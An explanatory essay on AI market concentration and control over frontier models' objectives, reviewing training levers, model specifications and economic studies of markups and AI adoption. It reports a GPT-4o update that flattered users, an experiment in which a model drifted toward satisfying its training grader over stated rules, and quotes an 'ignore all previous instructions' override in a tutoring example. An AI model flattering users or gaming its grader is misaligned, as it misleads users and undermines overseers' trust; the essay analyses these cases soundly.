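# Does AI-driven market concentration change who controls the objectives of frontier models?

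## What it means to control a model's objectives, and how concentration could matter

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), or Google. When a developer decides how its model should answer, the decision affects all of the model's users at once. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement from the spring of 2025, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and acknowledged that a single default personality could not suit them all.

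People often treat two worries about this arrangement as one. AI may be concentrating sales in fewer firms, and those firms may shape their models to serve their own interests. Either could be true without the other, and whether concentration makes such shaping worse is a separate question.

A model's objectives are what training and instructions lead it to pursue, prefer and refuse in deployment, as shown by its behaviour. Having objectives in this sense does not imply having inner wishes. Controlling a model's objectives means being able to change them and to prevent others from changing them.

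### The levers

Training starts from a base model that has learned to continue text. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company then tunes this model on examples of ideal answers and runs reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, safety, agreement with the company's written rules and whether users like the answer, among other things. OpenAI shapes the model's behaviour by choosing the signals and how much each one weighs. In April 2025, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to an update of GPT‑4o. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. The updated model was more likely to encourage users' angry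 or impulsive plans.

A specification is a developer's written statement of how its models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. Anthropic's is a constitution, which Askell and Carlsmith describe in *Claude's Constitution* as the "final authority" on the company's vision for Claude. A specification changes a model's behaviour only if it is used in training. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's model criticises and revises its own responses against the constitution during training, so that the company does not rely on human feedback alone. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should write the plan, and it would violate the spec by first asking the user to justify the venture ethically. A developer with other views could write the opposite rule, and its model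 would then ask for that justification first.

The behaviour a developer specifies for a model can differ from the behaviour its training rewards. OpenAI described a test of this on its alignment blog. Researchers trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the automatic grader used in training rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in code) while EU law requires ordinary for-loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then subtracted the second copy's rate of list comprehensions from the first's. The result is 1 if both copies always follow the grader and −1 if both always follow the law. This measure moved towards the grader across successive snapshots of a training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The test is weak evidence about finished products, because its stakes were trivial and the run aimed at capabilities,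 but it is a reason to examine what a developer rewards as well as what it publishes.

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Training can lag behind revisions to the text and cannot cover every situation. A model can also give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. Developers can therefore steer a model toward the objectives they choose, but only approximately.

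Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before the user writes anything, is faster because it needs no retraining. The legal-affairs site Lawfare quotes a line from the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5 that tells Claude to leave out bullet points if a person asks for none. Without that line, Claude might start using them again. When OpenAI saw how its GPT‑4o update was behaving, staff altered the system prompt late on a Sunday night. They began restoring the older model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Outsiders may not see such edits, although Anthropic publishes its prompts. The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) notes that business customers may not know that OpenAI's system messages exist or what they contain.

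A usage policy governs the customer. When OpenAI introduced the first draft of the Model Spec in 2024, it raised the case of phishing emails, which trick people into handing over passwords. A security company may want them to train its filters, while a scammer wants to send them. If a developer has a policy against fraud and can enforce it, it can let the model write the emails and then act against the scammer. Without such a policy, it must refuse both customers or serve both. Few conversations break such rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that requests violating the company's election rules made up about 0.002% of 250,000 conversations from a single week. That would be about five conversations, though the count misses anyone the policy deterred from asking.

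Developers leave the remaining choices to users and to business customers, who build applications on a model. (OpenAI calls these customers "developers", but here the word means the companies that train models.) OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks instructions from most to least authoritative: fixed rules that only OpenAI can write, OpenAI's adjustable rules, the business customer's instructions, the user's instructions, and defaults that context alone can displace. In one of its examples, a business customer has told an algebra tutor to give only hints, and a student tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. Under the Spec, the tutor should give another hint, although a student using the model without the tutor's instructions could get the whole solution. OpenAI replaced this text in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared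 the two versions and found the ranking fundamentally unchanged.

OpenAI gave business customers so much latitude because it trusted that those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users "will be less competitive in an open market", as the 2025 text put it. Users who dislike OpenAI's own rules, which rank highest, can also switch to a rival. How much that option helps them depends on how competitive the market for frontier models is.

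Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers owe users duties like those a trustee owes a beneficiary, because developers exercise continuing discretion over systems people come to rely on, and users cannot inspect the training data, the evaluations or the process of revision. Lange doubts that the option to leave is worth much, since it does not protect users from choices that developers make for reasons unrelated to users' welfare. This argument applies however many developers there are. A company with fifty rivals has the same means of control over its models as a monopolist, and concentration could only change how freely it uses them. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, are a partial exception, and Lange leaves open what duties apply, and to whom, when users run such models themselves.

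### Concentration and market power

Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all *n* firms, with each share *s* in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index runs from near 0, for a market of many small firms, to 10,000, for a market with a single firm. Squaring the market shares gives large firms extra weight.

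Market power is a firm's ability to raise prices or worsen its product without losing most of its customers. Economists often measure it by the markup, which is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit. Markups are harder to interpret for frontier models because much of a model's cost comes before the first sale, so a developer can earn a high markup on each answer and still lose money overall. People on a free plan pay nothing, so market power over them would have to show up as a worse product, such as a model that serves someone else's ends at their expense.

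Customers do not necessarily suffer in a concentrated market. A superstar firm is a very productive firm that takes a large and growing share of its industry's sales, and it may do so by offering cheaper or better products than its rivals. In a winner-take-most market, a small lead in quality or cost brings most of the sales. Even then, the leader may have little room for abuse if the market is contestable, meaning that rivals can enter and customers can leave easily. The threat of losing customers can restrain a firm even when it has few current competitors.

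*Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic analysis of the market for frontier models, describes fierce competition among the leading companies today. It also finds large economies of scale and scope, which means that unit costs fall as a firm makes more of one product or a wider range of products, and these may concentrate the market in future. The paper examines two dangers in particular: tipping, in which a lead grows into dominance, and vertical integration, in which one company owns several stages of production, such as the computing infrastructure and the model that runs on it. It also discusses how concentration could become an unprecedented accumulation of power as AI grows more transformative.

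### Adopters and developers

An adopter is a firm that uses AI in its own business without training frontier models, such as a retailer that forecasts demand or a bank that screens loan applications. The claim that AI increases concentration can be about adopters or about developers, and people often treat evidence for one as proof of the other. But concentration can rise in one group without rising in the other. Large retailers could take market share from small ones with AI that they buy from a dozen competing developers, and a single dominant developer could sell to so many small firms that other industries became less concentrated.

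Adopters also have fewer ways than developers to control a model's objectives. In another example from the October 2025 Model Spec, a shop instructs its assistant to steer conversations towards the shop's own products. When a customer asks for a competitor's product, the assistant mentions the shop's similar ones. If that shop came to dominate retailing, many more people would use an assistant that favours its products, but the shop still could not change the model's training or the rules that rank above its own. Concentration among adopters could affect the objectives of frontier models indirectly. A very large customer might bargain with a developer over how a model behaves, or grow rich enough to train frontier models itself, though each possibility would need its own evidence.

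### The argument in four links

The argument that concentration changes who controls models' objectives depends on four claims: AI raises concentration, concentration gives developers market power, market power frees developers to follow their own incentives, and those incentives affect how models behave. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41%.

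The first link requires that concentration rise and that AI be the cause. It fails if new developers keep entering, if open-weight models stay close behind the best closed ones, or if markets were concentrating anyway for other reasons. A finding that AI-using retailers grew faster than their rivals would support a claim about retailing, but not about the market for frontier models.

Having few sellers does not create market power if customers can easily switch, and switching may be easier for businesses than for individuals. A company that can move its software from one developer's model to another's with little work is hard for either developer to exploit. An individual who has used one assistant for months is in a weaker position. Lange lists what such a person has invested: information shared, conversational history, personalisation and emotional attachment. Much of that may not transfer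 to a rival's product. The second link, from few sellers to market power, could therefore hold for individuals but not for companies.

A developer with market power may still answer to regulators, courts, investors or its own staff, and any of these could break the third link. Competition may also give developers a bad incentive. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT‑4o because the users who tried it liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. A developer that could easily lose its users has reason to reward whatever they click on. Market power could weaken that incentive, since a developer with a secure position could ignore the clicks. The episode doesn't settle the matter, because a dominant firm may chase approval too, but it shows that pressure from customers doesn't always improve a model.

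Developers state some of their incentives openly. OpenAI names protection from legal and reputational harm among the goals behind its Model Spec, and Askell and Carlsmith call Claude central to Anthropic's commercial success. These incentives can affect a model's answers only through the levers. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI forbade its models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal. The fourth link fails if training makes such a rule effective, if training is too imprecise to pass the incentive on to the model, or if users would want the profitable behaviour on reflection. Where the link holds, the result is what the philosophers Gabriel and Keeling, whom Lange cites, call "Type 4 misalignment", in which an AI system advances its developer's interests at the user's expense.

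### Questions for the cases

The last link can hold without the first three, because a developer in a crowded market can also make a model serve its own interests. Evidence of self-serving behaviour therefore does not by itself show that concentration has had an effect. Four questions help to distinguish such behaviour from the effects of concentration in the cases that involve developers and governments.

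1. Who could change the objectives? Formal authority and practical access can differ. At OpenAI a broad group of staff from several departments approves changes to the Model Spec, while the repair of April 2025 shows that an edit to the system prompt can go live overnight.
2. What incentive did they have? Revenue is the obvious candidate, but an owner's opinions, fear of regulation, a government contract or a sincere view about safety can move a developer just as well.
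3. Did market position make it possible? This is the hardest to answer, because it asks what the same people would have done with closer rivals and more mobile customers, and whether they would have paid for it in lost users.
4. Who could stop or reverse it? When the company that made a change also undoes it, users are better off, but they still depend on that company's judgement. A rival, a court, a board or a regulator that can force the reversal puts a limit on the developer's control.

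## The growth of superstar firms and markups in the United States

Economists were debating concentration and market power in the US economy well before generative AI. Their main evidence ends in the 2010s, so it cannot show how frontier models have affected markets. It is still relevant to the first two links of the argument, because it covers hundreds of industries in which sales may have shifted to fewer firms and those firms may have gained the power to charge more.

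Part of this evidence comes from research on the labour share, which is the part of the value produced by a firm, an industry or a country that goes to workers. The labour share has fallen in the United States and many other rich countries in recent decades, and economists disagree about why. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) attributes much of the fall to the growth of very productive firms that need relatively little labour for each dollar of sales.

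### How sales move to superstar firms

In their model, a firm's labour share depends on its markup:

labour share = α / m

Here *m* is the markup and α is the elasticity of output with respect to labour, meaning the percentage by which output rises when the firm uses 1% more labour. Suppose α is 0.6 for every firm. An ordinary firm with a markup of 1.2 then pays its workers 50% of its value added (its sales minus the materials and services it buys in). A more productive rival passes only part of its lower costs on to customers through lower prices, so it has a higher markup of 1.5 and a labour share of 40%. If this rival grows from 30% of the industry to 60%, and neither firm's markup or labour share changes, the industry's labour share falls from 47% to 44% and its average markup rises from 1.29 to 1.38.

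Stronger competition could shift sales toward the most productive firms. When buyers can compare prices more easily, or when trade brings in more sellers, high-cost firms shrink or close and the most efficient producers take their customers, so concentration rises. But tougher competition also lowers each firm's markup, which raises its labour share. In the model used by Autor and colleagues, the overall labour share falls only if productivity is very unequal, with the best firms even further ahead than in the Pareto distribution that economists usually assume. Autor and colleagues accept that other causes could move sales in the same direction. Network effects make a service more valuable as more people use it, and some software costs so much that only a large firm can justify buying or building it. They give the example of Walmart, whose systems for tracking stock and deliveries might not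 have been worth the cost for a smaller retailer.

They tested the account on the US Economic Census, a compulsory survey of employers that the government carries out every five years. Their data run from 1982 to 2012 and cover 676 industries in manufacturing, retail, wholesale, services, finance, and utilities and transport. Sales became more concentrated, on average, in all six sectors. In manufacturing, where the data are richest, payroll fell by about 16 percentage points as a share of value added. Autor and colleagues divided that fall into four parts:

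| Source of the change in manufacturing, 1982–2012 | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Change in the average labour share of surviving firms | −2.93 |
| Shift of value added between surviving firms | −13.15 |
| Firms that closed | −5.14 |
| New firms | +5.15 |
| Total | −16.07 |

The shift between surviving firms accounts for about 82% of the fall in the labour share. When health insurance and other benefits are added to payroll, the labour share falls by 18.48 points and the shift accounts for 18.67 points, slightly more than the whole fall.

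These proportions depend on the method. The first row of the table is a simple average, in which a ten-person workshop counts as much as a carmaker. With a method that gives large firms more weight, declines inside firms explained more of the total, and most of those declines were in the larger firms. Payroll also fell less relative to sales outside manufacturing. It fell by 0.85 points in retail and 0.08 points in wholesale, and it rose in services and finance. The shift towards firms with low labour shares lowered the overall labour share in every sector, but outside manufacturing the average surviving firm's labour share rose.

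Labour share fell more in the industries that became more concentrated. In manufacturing, a rise of 10 percentage points in the top four firms' share of sales over five years went with a fall of about 1.5 points in payroll's share of value added. Patents and productivity also grew faster in the concentrating industries, as one would expect if better firms were winning customers. However, the correlations are weak, at about 0.13 between the growth of concentration and that of value added per worker, and about 0.06 for a broader productivity measure that also accounts for capital, energy and materials. Concentration also rose more where new ideas, judging by patent citations, were spreading more slowly, so some leading firms may have grown because rivals found it harder to copy them. Autor and colleagues think weaker antitrust enforcement is unlikely to be the main cause, since Europe has similar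 trends and stricter enforcement, but they describe their test of that explanation as partial.

### Inferring a markup from a firm's accounts

Concentration figures don't show what firms can charge. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020) tried to measure markups in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*. This is difficult because company accounts report a firm's total spending but not the cost of producing one more unit.

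Their solution uses a variable input, which is something a firm can buy more or less of within a year, such as materials. If a firm buys 1% more of the input, its spending on that input rises by 1% and its output rises by θ percent, where θ is the output elasticity of the input. The extra spending divided by the extra output is the cost of one more unit. Dividing the price by that cost gives:

markup = θ × sales / spending on the variable input

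Suppose a firm sells 100 units at $1 each, spends $70 on variable inputs and has an elasticity of 0.85. Buying 1% more inputs would cost it 70 cents and yield 0.85 of a unit, so one more unit costs about 82 cents. The markup is the price divided by that cost, which equals 0.85 × 100 / 70, or about 1.21. If the firm's spending on inputs later falls to $53 while its sales stay the same, the markup rises to 0.85 × 100 / 53, or about 1.60. The method assumes that firms minimise their costs and cannot influence the price of the input, but it does not require a theory of how they compete.

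De Loecker and colleagues applied the formula to listed US companies from 1955 to 2016. These companies are few, but they employed 29% of private-sector workers in 2000. The average sales-weighted markup rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, almost exactly the two values in the example. The researchers estimated a separate elasticity for each sector and let it vary over time, but a constant elasticity of 0.85 gave a similar pattern, so nearly all of the rise comes from the growing gap between sales and spending on inputs.

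The increase came from the top of the distribution. The median markup did not change, while the markup at the 90th percentile rose from 1.5 to 2.5. About two-thirds of the rise in the average came from sales moving to firms with high markups, which matches the superstar account. Most of the rest came from firms that raised their own markups, and De Loecker and colleagues interpret this part as a sign of greater pricing power. They found increases across all sectors, though they had expected technology companies to stand out.

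Part of a markup may cover overhead, such as research, advertising and head-office staff, and overhead grew from 15% to 21% of total costs. But the average profit rate, after subtracting overhead and the cost of capital, also rose, from about 1% of sales in 1980 to about 8% in 2016. De Loecker and colleagues conclude that firms were charging more than they needed to cover their overhead.

### Which costs count as variable

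Company accounts usually split operating costs into two categories. Cost of goods sold is what a firm spends directly on producing its goods. Selling, general and administrative expenses (SG&A) include advertising, sales staff and executives' salaries. De Loecker and colleagues treat cost of goods sold as the variable input and SG&A as overhead.

Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2024), in *Trends in Competition in the United States*, object that the accounting categories do not match the economic ones. A manufacturer's cost of goods sold includes the rent on its factory, which stays the same when output rises. A sales agent's commission rises with every sale, yet it counts as SG&A. Some carmakers have reported no SG&A at all in some years. In Shapiro and Yurukoglu's view, the formula therefore measures something closer to operating profitability than to the markup. They list estimates by other economists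 who used the same database of listed companies and made different choices:

| Estimate | What differs | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Loecker and colleagues | Original method | 1.21 (1980) | 1.61 (2016) |
| James Traina | Counts SG&A as variable | about 1.10 | about 1.16, some forty years later |
| Chris Edmond and co-authors | Weights firms by costs, not sales | about 1.10 (1980) | about 1.25 (2015) |
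| Mert Demirer | Manufacturing only, with a more flexible model of production | about 1.15 (1980) | about 1.35 (2015) |

All four series rise, but Traina's rises by only 6 points, compared with 40 in the original. The right choice of weights depends on the question. Edmond and co-authors weight by costs because, in their model, a cost-weighted average is more informative about economic welfare. De Loecker and colleagues prefer sales weights because cost weights would hide the movement of sales towards firms with high markups, which is much of what they want to measure.

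*A Celebration of Concentration*, a reply to Shapiro and Yurukoglu on the competition policy website The Sling, dismisses the complaint about accounting. It argues that if companies have always put some fixed costs under cost of goods sold, the level of the markup may be wrong but the trend should still be right, and that only a change in accounting habits over time could create a false increase.

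This defence does not account for firms' growth, a problem that Shapiro and Yurukoglu had raised. Suppose a firm's cost of goods sold includes $20 of factory rent, and it charges $1 for a unit that costs 50 cents to make. When it sells 100 units, its recorded costs are $70 and the formula gives a markup of 1.21. If it expands abroad and sells 200 units, its recorded costs are $120 and the formula gives 1.42, even though its price, marginal cost and accounting habits have not changed. Expansion of this kind was common. Among the listed companies that reported domestic sales, the average domestic share of sales fell from 93.7% in 1980 to 75.1% in 2021. It is unknown how much of the measured rise in markups this explains, because that depends on how much fixed cost each firm records as cost of goods sold.

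### National and local markets

The concentration figures have a different problem, which is that Autor and colleagues measured sales across the whole country, but people buy many things locally. Shapiro and Yurukoglu give the example of hardware stores. Suppose 100 cities of equal size each have one independent store. Every store is a local monopoly, so the HHI is 10,000 in each city but only 100 for the country. If two national chains then replace the independents and split the sales in every city equally, the national HHI rises fiftyfold to 5,000, while the HHI in each city falls to 5,000 because customers there now have two stores to choose from instead of one.

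Concentration may have fallen in local markets while it rose nationally. Esteban Rossi-Hansberg and co-authors, whose work Shapiro and Yurukoglu review, found this pattern, but their data are weak because the company that supplied the local sales figures had estimated most of them from broader totals.

Industry categories can cover too many products as well as too large an area. The census category for software publishers includes operating systems, databases and computer games, which are not substitutes for one another. A 2023 study by Lanier Benkard and co-authors avoided this problem by using consumer surveys that separate products such as mouthwash and sunscreen. In the median market, the top four firms' share fell from about 77.5% in 1994 to about 72.5% in 2019. When the researchers grouped the same products into broader sectors, concentration was lower and rising, as in the census.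 Successful companies seem to have expanded into neighbouring product markets, which made the broader sectors more concentrated but gave buyers in each market more choice.

The surveys cover consumer products with national reach, so they leave out hospitals, plumbers and most of what businesses sell to one another. They also show that narrow markets are highly concentrated, though less so than before, with the top four firms' share far above the roughly 40% that the census gives for manufacturing. Mary Amiti and Sebastian Heise found that the rise in manufacturing concentration disappears when foreign sellers are counted.

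The local part of this objection is weaker for software, because companies can sell it nationwide from one place. The choice of product category is a bigger problem, because we could learn almost nothing from a developer's share of "software" about whether its customers could find a substitute for its model.

### Competition at work or market power

Shapiro and Yurukoglu use these measurement problems to support a broader argument. They compare two explanations of the trends. In one, competition declined, perhaps because regulators allowed too many mergers. In the other, which they call "competition in action", efficient firms grew by giving customers more for their money. Technology that raises fixed costs and lowers the cost of each unit would increase both concentration and markups, even if customers were better off. In the journal version of the paper, Shapiro and Yurukoglu (2026) conclude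 that many of the trends probably reflect competition at work.

Shapiro and Yurukoglu cite Sharat Ganapati's finding that output and productivity grew faster in industries where concentration rose more. If firms had been using new market power to restrict supply, output in those industries should have grown more slowly. Shapiro and Yurukoglu also compare the United States with the European Union, which many critics of US policy regard as stricter on mergers. The top four firms' share of broadly defined industries rose by 4 to 7 points in Europe, much as it did in the United States, so lax American merger policy is unlikely to be the main cause of the increase. Christopher Conlon and co-authors found no correlation between how much a sector's markups grew and how much its prices grew.

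The Sling does not address Ganapati's finding. Shapiro and Yurukoglu point out that the decline in the labour share seems to be global, and The Sling replies that companies may have been consolidating in similar ways around the world. It also objects that Conlon and co-authors had few observations for several sectors, and that they warned that a correlation might exist even though they had not found one. Many dominant companies grew through acquisitions as well as better products. Facebook bought Instagram, for example, and Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick. The Sling adds that Shapiro has consulted for Amazon, Apple and Google, though this does not affect the data.

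The Sling argues more convincingly that the origin of a markup does not decide whether a firm has market power. If a firm's costs fall and competition does not force its prices down to match, the firm has market power, even if it became efficient fairly and its customers gained. *Dominant Firms in the Digital Age* (Eeckhout, 2026), a set of lecture slides by one of the economists behind the original markup estimates, describes prices that fall while costs fall faster. Buyers then pay less than they used to but more than they would if the firm had closer rivals. The comparison with closer rivals matters more for who controls a model's objectives, because a developer that won its customers by merit could still choose those objectives freely if no rival were good enough for customers to switch to.

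The Sling also points out a gap between Shapiro and Yurukoglu's conclusion and their analysis. They say the evidence does not show a widespread decline in competition, but much of their argument is that economy-wide data cannot distinguish a decline from healthy competition. That argument cannot establish that competition is healthy either. They propose studying industries one at a time, and the results differ. They consider the case for stricter control of hospital mergers overwhelming, and they cite a finding that Whirlpool's 2006 purchase of its rival Maytag raised the price of Whirlpool clothes dryers by 17%. Their evidence on airline and retail mergers is mixed.

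### New estimates in 2025 and 2026

Benkard, Miller and Yurukoglu (2026), in a comment with the same title as De Loecker and colleagues' article *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, found that the original article's computer code left out 27% of the available observations. The article did not mention this. Most of the missing observations lacked a figure for selling, general and administrative expenses, which the markup formula does not use. Ford, Delta Air Lines and UPS are among the companies that have not consistently reported this figure.

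With those observations restored, the average markup still reached a similar level by 2016, but it rose more slowly until the last few years, and almost all of the increase came from finance and insurance. Markups in that sector are hard to interpret because the database counts the interest a lender earns as sales, but usually doesn't count the interest it pays as cost of goods sold. By this method, the markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae rose from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average markup rose from just under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to about 1.35 in 2016.

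The fuller data also changed the explanation for the rise. Firms' own markups fell on average, but the aggregate markup rose because sales shifted to high-markup firms. If weaker competition had let firms in general raise their prices, markups within firms should have risen. Markups at the top of the distribution still grew, though by about half as much as in the original article.

De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger replied in October 2025 that these results were "entirely driven by outliers" in pharmaceutical manufacturing, where some small firms have very low sales relative to their costs. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire industry, and their estimates hardly changed. This is a fairer test than removing only the firms with low markups, which would automatically raise the average. Yurukoglu co-wrote both this comment and the earlier review, so the two are not independent criticisms.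 However, Benkard and colleagues have published their code so others can check their work.

De Loecker and Eeckhout still defend the original estimates. In *The Macroeconomics of Market Power*, a survey of the field, they maintain that markups, profit rates and stock-market values have risen since 1980, and that the movement of sales between firms explains much of the rise in markups. In January 2026 Eeckhout presented an increase in markups from 1.2 to 1.6. His slides also report a rise from 1.45 to 1.93 in a separate model that uses census data on sectors whose goods can be traded over long distances.

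Both sides agree that sales have moved towards firms with high markups. They disagree about whether those firms also gained the power to raise their markups further, and whether the average markup outside the finance sector rose by about 5 points or by several times as much. The superstar account fits the new data better than the claim that market power increased throughout the economy.

### What markups leave out

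The census data used by Autor and colleagues end in 2012, and the company accounts used by De Loecker and colleagues end in 2016, years before the release of ChatGPT. Neither group set out to measure the effect of AI, and testing whether firms' use of AI has made industries more concentrated requires separate evidence. The superstar mechanism may still be relevant to AI developers, since frontier models also have large fixed costs.

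Markups measure pricing power. They are calculated from an elasticity, a firm's sales and its spending on inputs, so they don't measure what a product is designed to do. Two developers could both have a markup of 1.6 but train their models to follow opposite rules for handling a tobacco company's business plan. If a developer made its model more flattering, its markup would change only if sales or costs did, and an increase might mean either that users liked the change or that they had no good alternative.

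Markups also don't measure political influence. Eeckhout's slides describe a cycle in which market power produces profits, profits pay for lobbying, and lobbying wins regulation that protects market power. Shapiro and Yurukoglu set political power aside as an important but separate subject that needs other kinds of evidence. If the cycle exists, it could weaken the regulators who might otherwise restrain a dominant developer. A small markup would not rule out the cycle, and a company can also lobby with investors' money long before it earns a profit.

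## Whether AI use has concentrated US industries since 2010

Company accounts don't show whether a firm uses AI, so economists studying its effect on industry concentration have looked at the people firms hire. Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, found that US industries that invested more in AI between 2010 and 2018 became more concentrated. Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026), in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, found the same link for those years but almost none for 2019 to 2025. They suggest that concentration rises while few firms use AI and falls once smaller firms adopt it.

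### Job advertisements as a sign of AI use

Firooz and colleagues used data from Lightcast, a company that collects job advertisements from more than 40,000 websites. They counted an advertisement as AI-related if it contained a keyword such as "machine learning" or "prompt engineering". They measured a firm's AI intensity as the share of its advertisements that were AI-related. Nationally, this share grew from about 0.5% in 2010 to about 2.5% in 2025.

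This measure of adoption misses firms that buy chatbot subscriptions for their staff but hire no specialists. It may also count some unrelated jobs, because its keywords include "transformers", which can mean a kind of neural network or a piece of electrical equipment.

The researchers grouped firms into narrow industries and matched the advertisements with the accounts of listed companies. They tested whether concentration or markups rose more in industries where AI intensity rose more. They compared industries within the same broad sector and adjusted for each industry's initial sales, employment and wages. The test covers 88 industries in the first period and 86 in the second, all with at least five listed firms.

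Each number below is the extra change in an industry whose AI intensity grew by one standard deviation more, a typical difference between industries. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Outcome | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest firm's share of sales | 0.081 (0.017), significant at 1% | 0.001 (0.013), not significant |
| Logarithm of the HHI | 0.262 (0.042), significant at 1% | 0.006 (0.038), not significant |
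| Logarithm of the markup | 0.052 (0.027), significant only at 10% | 0.042 (0.015), significant at 5% |

In the first period, the largest firm's share rose by about 8 percentage points more in the industry with faster AI growth. That industry's HHI ended about 30% higher than it otherwise would have, for example at 2,600 instead of 2,000. In the second period, the differences were 0.1 points and 0.6%. The plausible range for the second-period difference in the largest firm's share is roughly −3 to +3 points, which rules out a link as strong as the earlier one.

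The evidence that markups rise with AI comes mostly from the years since 2019. When Firooz and colleagues added industries with fewer than five listed firms, the link between AI and markups disappeared in the earlier years (−0.002) but remained in the later ones (0.035, significant at 5%).

All of these numbers are correlations. A company might hire AI specialists because it is growing, or a third factor might cause both the hiring and the growth. The second period includes the pandemic, which could have moved sales between firms for reasons unrelated to AI. The data cover only listed companies, so they miss sales that moved to or from private firms and foreign sellers.

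### How AI helped large firms before 2019

Babina and colleagues have better evidence on cause and effect, at least for individual firms. They measured how often other skills appeared alongside three core AI skills (machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing) in 180 million job advertisements. They then searched the résumés of 535 million people for the most AI-related skills to count the AI workers each firm actually employed. They left out the technology sectors, so their results are mainly about firms that adopt AI.

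Between 2010 and 2018, sales grew 19.5% more at firms whose share of AI workers rose by one additional standard deviation. The link was much stronger among firms that were already large. Firms that invested in AI had not been growing unusually fast beforehand, and their extra growth came two to three years after the investment.

Babina and colleagues also compared firms by how much they had recruited from universities with strong AI research before 2010, when few companies outside the technology sectors wanted AI specialists. These ties made it easier to hire such specialists later, and firms with stronger ties invested more in AI and grew faster. This makes it more likely that AI caused some of the growth, provided that the ties did not help the firms in other ways. The researchers checked several alternative explanations, including the universities' strength in computer science as a whole.

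Faster growth at large firms should make an industry more concentrated, and Babina and colleagues found a modest link between growth in AI workers and concentration across 275 industries. With their full set of controls, one standard deviation more growth in AI workers went with an extra 1.4 points in the largest firm's market share and about 120 points in the HHI, which runs to 10,000. Both results are significant only at the 10% level. Census data that include private firms gave a larger increase in the HHI, although the measure of AI still covered only listed companies. Babina and colleagues caution that these results may not be causal, because industries that invested in AI could differ from the rest in other ways.

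Firooz and colleagues say their early results confirm these findings, but the two studies agree more on the direction of the link than on its size. Firooz and colleagues' estimate for the largest firm's share is nearly six times that of Babina and colleagues. In their wider sample of 170 industries, it is 5.6 points, still four times as large. The estimates evidently depend heavily on which industries are included and how AI is measured.

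In the 2010s, AI mainly helped firms develop new products. Firms that invested in it registered more trademarks and patented more products, but Babina and colleagues found no increase in sales per worker or in productivity. They suggest that large firms gained more because they had more data to train AI systems on. A firm that buys access to a frontier model today depends less on its own data, which is one reason this pattern might not last.

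### Why concentration could rise and then fall

Firooz and colleagues built a mathematical model of an economy to explain why the link weakened. In the model, more productive firms are larger. Any firm can start using AI by paying a fixed cost, for instance for retraining staff and reorganising work, and then buys as much AI as it needs.

Suppose AI costs $5 million a year to set up and maintain, regardless of a firm's size. A large firm has sales of $400 million, and several smaller rivals have sales of $100 million each.

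1. At first, AI saves a firm 2% of its sales. The large firm saves $8 million and adopts it. A small firm would save only $2 million, so it does not.
2. AI gets cheaper, and the saving grows to 4%. A small firm would save $4 million, which is still too little. The large firm now saves $16 million, cuts its prices and takes customers from its rivals. Concentration rises.
3. The saving reaches 6%. A small firm would now save $6 million, so the small firms adopt AI too. Their costs fall, they win back some customers, and concentration falls.

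Cheaper AI has two opposite effects on concentration. It helps firms that already use AI to grow, and it leads other firms to adopt it. Firooz and colleagues call these the AI-usage channel and the AI-adoption channel. In their full model, more productive firms face a higher fixed cost of adopting AI but also benefit more from it, and only firms above a certain level of productivity adopt it.

Concentration also rises and then falls if the change begins with a drop in the fixed cost, even though the extra demand then makes AI more expensive. The first firms to respond are fairly large, so their growth adds to concentration, while later adopters are smaller. Firooz and colleagues also tried a version in which firms improve their AI with their own data. Large firms gain a further advantage in this version because they generate more data, but concentration still falls once enough firms have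 adopted AI.

The "new users" in this account are existing firms. The model keeps the number of firms that sell goods fixed, so it leaves out start-ups, which could reduce concentration further, and closures, which could increase it. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, cites research that found that the creation of AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT.

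### Has the United States passed the turning point?

In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues conclude that concentration should fall as AI spreads further, because US adoption, at about 18%, is already past that peak. The 18% figure comes from a Census Bureau survey described in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026). The survey's figure had risen to 24.6% by the two weeks to 4 October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

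The comparison is less reassuring than it seems because 15.2% of firms in the model use AI, not 18%, even after Firooz and colleagues adjusted it to match US data as closely as they could. The simulated economy is therefore almost exactly where concentration peaks, so a little more AI use barely changes concentration.

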